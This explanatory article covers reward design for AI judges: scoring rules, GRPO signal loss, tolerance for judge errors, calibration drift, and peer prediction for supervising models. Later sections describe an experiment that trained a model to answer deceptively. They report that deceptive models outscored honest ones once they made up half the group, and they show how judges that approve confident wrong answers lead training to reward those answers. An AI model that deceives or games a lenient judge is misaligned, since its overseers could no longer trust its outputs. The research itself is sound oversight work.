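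Forecasting resembles reviewing other people's work, because the forecaster can't influence the outcome. The comparison included the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores, and two rules from the beta family, which lets the designer choose which thresholds get the most weight. Beta(2,8) emphasises low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%. The last column is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't.

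| Training reward | Brier penalty | Expected calibration error | Correct ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 74% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 74% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 74% |
| No further training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72% |

A forecaster that always stated 28.5% would have a Brier penalty of 0.204. All five rewards improved on the untrained model, and four gave similar penalties. The fifth, Beta(8,8), left the calibration error almost as high as before. Most of the events were unlikely, and this rule gives little reward for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% chance. A team that needs accurate probabilities near a particular threshold should therefore avoid a rule that puts most of its weight elsewhere.

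Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for the logarithmic and Brier rewards. The average Brier penalties were again almost the same (0.165 and 0.166), but the logarithmic reward gave a lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066. A statistical breakdown of the errors showed that the Brier-trained forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the logarithmic-trained ones had less bias and less random variation. Averaging several reviews of each item reduces random variation, so a team that does this might prefer the Brier score.

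### Why approving everything gives no learning signal

Most of these experiments train the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers, often eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and many versions also divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

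Suppose three of eight answers are correct. A perfect judge gives those three a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.375. Subtracting the average from each reward leaves +0.625 for each correct answer and −0.375 for each wrong one. If a lenient judge approves all eight, every reward equals the average of 1 and every difference is 0. The model then learns nothing from this prompt, just as if the judge had rejected all eight.

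Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how judge errors affect the speed of learning. In their simplest model, every answer to a prompt is either correct or wrong, and the share of wrong answers, w, changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate, a constant set by the developer, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is again the true approval rate minus the false approval rate. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, and a weak judge only slows the fall. If J is zero, training pushes the share neither up nor down, and if J is negative, the share rises towards one. When the researchers trained a small model to write Python programs with artificial errors in the rewards, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J, as predicted.

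The typical judge of feedback on student programs had a J of 0.21. When half the answers are wrong, a model trained on such a judge's verdicts improves about 30% as fast as one trained on a perfect judge's. Thousands of the weaker judge's verdicts can therefore improve a model, even though each one carries little information.

This result assumes that the judge approves all kinds of wrong answer equally often, but real judges miss some kinds more often than others. If a judge approves 96% of correct answers but 99% of wrong answers that end with a confident summary, J is negative for that comparison, and training will favour those wrong answers over correct ones.

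Training a judge has the same problem. If all of a judge's reviews of an item state the same probability, they get the same reward, so comparing their rewards can't show which review was better. Garg and colleagues discarded groups of reviews like this. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, 57% of the groups of eight answers were all correct or all wrong. The calibrated judge was better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, but that could matter only in the other 43% of groups, which may be why the judge didn't produce a clearly better model.

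Probabilities can give the model a signal even when every verdict is the same. A judge that would approve all eight answers may still give them probabilities from 75% to 95%, and the model can learn from the differences if they reflect quality. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a related idea on 1,758 hard problems by giving wrong solutions partial credit for the steps before the first error. Accuracy was 75.3% with reference answers alone and 75.7% with this credit added, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

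### How much error training can tolerate

Other experiments also suggest that a judge can be fairly inaccurate but still useful for training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to the test results a model received while learning to program. The model's best score during training was 0.892 when the checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct programs and wrongly approved 5% of incorrect ones. With both error rates at 30%, the best score was 0.869. With both at 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, it was 0.781, though most of that probably reflects what the model could do before training. Nearly all these figures come from single runs, and using each run's best score makes the noisy runs look better than they were.

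Random errors are easier to tolerate than systematic ones because they tend to cancel out. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026), Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to answer medical, legal and financial questions, using real judges with their natural mistakes. The judge decided whether an answer met each criterion on a list, such as mentioning a particular warning, and the reward was a weighted sum of these decisions. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then graded the trained models' answers to other questions.

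The judges that agreed most with the three graders did not always produce the best models when used for training. On the medical questions, a model trained with GPT-oss-20B as the judge scored 0.37 and one trained with the much more expensive Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, even though GPT-oss-20B agreed more closely with the graders. A model trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B scored 0.45. Across all three fields, models trained with Gemma scored on average 0.01 below those trained with the best judge available, and grading with Gemma cost about 99% less than grading with the leading models.

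This tolerance has limits. The smallest model ended up worse than before training when its judge was LFM2 24B, which agreed poorly with the graders. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that served as its own judge also got worse, even though it agreed reasonably well with the graders.

The findings apply to rewards that combine many separate decisions, about a dozen per medical question, so some of a judge's errors can cancel within a single answer. Plesner and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with one version of GRPO, and did not systematically repeat runs to measure the effect of chance. The graders were also language models, which may share biases with the judges. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the opposite position, as its title indicates. Plesner and colleagues cite it as one of two papers that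 attribute some models' apparent ability to learn from random rewards to a bias in the training method and to test problems that had leaked into the training data.

A judge's errors can still mislead people who rely on its approvals, even if they don't affect training. Suppose a judge adds 20 percentage points to every probability. Subtracting the group average removes the 20 points, so training is unaffected as long as no probability reaches 100%. But a user who approves everything the judge rates above 80% would be approving items with as little as a 60% chance of being sound. Good training results are therefore weak evidence that a judge's approvals are reliable, which is another reason to keep training checks and deployed review separate, as OpenAI does.

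### The need for known outcomes

A scoring rule can't be applied until someone knows whether the item was sound. The experiments therefore mostly use questions with clear answers. Garg and colleagues removed proofs, ambiguous questions and questions with several parts from their maths problems, and Turtel and colleagues excluded events whose outcome was unclear. Much of what AI reviewers read is closer to the excluded material.

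Incomplete outcome data can make an honest reviewer overconfident. Suppose 10% of code changes are faulty, but developers discover only half of the faults. The training data would then label 95% of changes as sound, and a reviewer that predicted the labels perfectly would state 95% on average, although only 90% are sound. Similarly, a reviewer of conference papers trained on committee decisions would learn to state the probability of acceptance, which depends on the committee as well as the paper.

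Calibration can also fail when the pool of answers changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their judge's adjustment to a set of answers of which 36% were correct. On the full set of training problems, most of which the small model could solve, the judge's probabilities were on average about five percentage points too low. On the hard problems, 17% of the answers were correct, but the judge's average probability was 28%. Errors in these directions are what one would expect if the adjustment stays fixed while the base rate changes.

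With a threshold of 50%, the judge approved 65% of the correct answers to the hard problems and between 9% and 10% of the incorrect ones. It therefore approved about 19% of these answers, close to the 17% that were correct, so the approval rate alone did not show that about four in ten of the approved answers were wrong.

The judge had similar trouble with programs, which it read but did not run. When it was more than 90% sure that a program was correct, it was right only 74% of the time. Refitting the two numbers on 100 labelled programs lowered the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090, so a team can reduce the problem if it can get a small number of labels from the new pool.

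### Peer prediction

Where nobody can establish the outcome, researchers have proposed scoring reviewers against one another in a way that avoids the faults of majority agreement. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted one such method, peer prediction, to language models. A third model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without any help and then after reading another model's answer. The second model's score is

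log P(first answer, given the second answer) − log P(first answer)

If reading the second answer raises the expert's estimate from 40% to 60%, the score is 0.58 bits. If it lowers the estimate to 20%, the score is −1 bit.

The score rewards a reviewer for providing information about another reviewer's answer, not merely for agreeing with it. Suppose a panel of reviewers approves nearly everything, and the expert already gives a 94% chance that the next reviewer will approve. Reading one more approval hardly changes this estimate, so a reviewer that always approves scores about zero, although it would do very well under a reward for agreeing with the majority.

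Honest answers are then an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by being the only one to deviate. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The proof assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues show that approximate honesty still holds when these beliefs differ somewhat, if the group is large and varied enough.

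In their main experiment, they first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which they computed using an expert with only 135 million parameters and without reference answers. The model recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than when a judge with 7 billion parameters graded the answers directly.

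Peer prediction is less reliable for judging single answers. With a 500-million-parameter expert, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19, compared with 0.24 for direct grading by the 7-billion-parameter judge. When the 7-billion-parameter model was the expert, the correlation was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score lower. The method also works much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, but −0.56 for general knowledge. A team would need some labelled items to check whether the method works for its own material. It would also need labels to turn the scores into probabilities, because a score in bits has no fixed relation to the chance that an item is sound.

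The guarantee of honesty covers only a model that deviates alone. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group, though with a much smaller expert the honest ones often still scored higher. Honest models can also make the same mistake. All fourteen judges in Jain and colleagues' study missed the same quarter of the invalid comments, and peer prediction cannot distinguish such a shared mistake from a shared insight.
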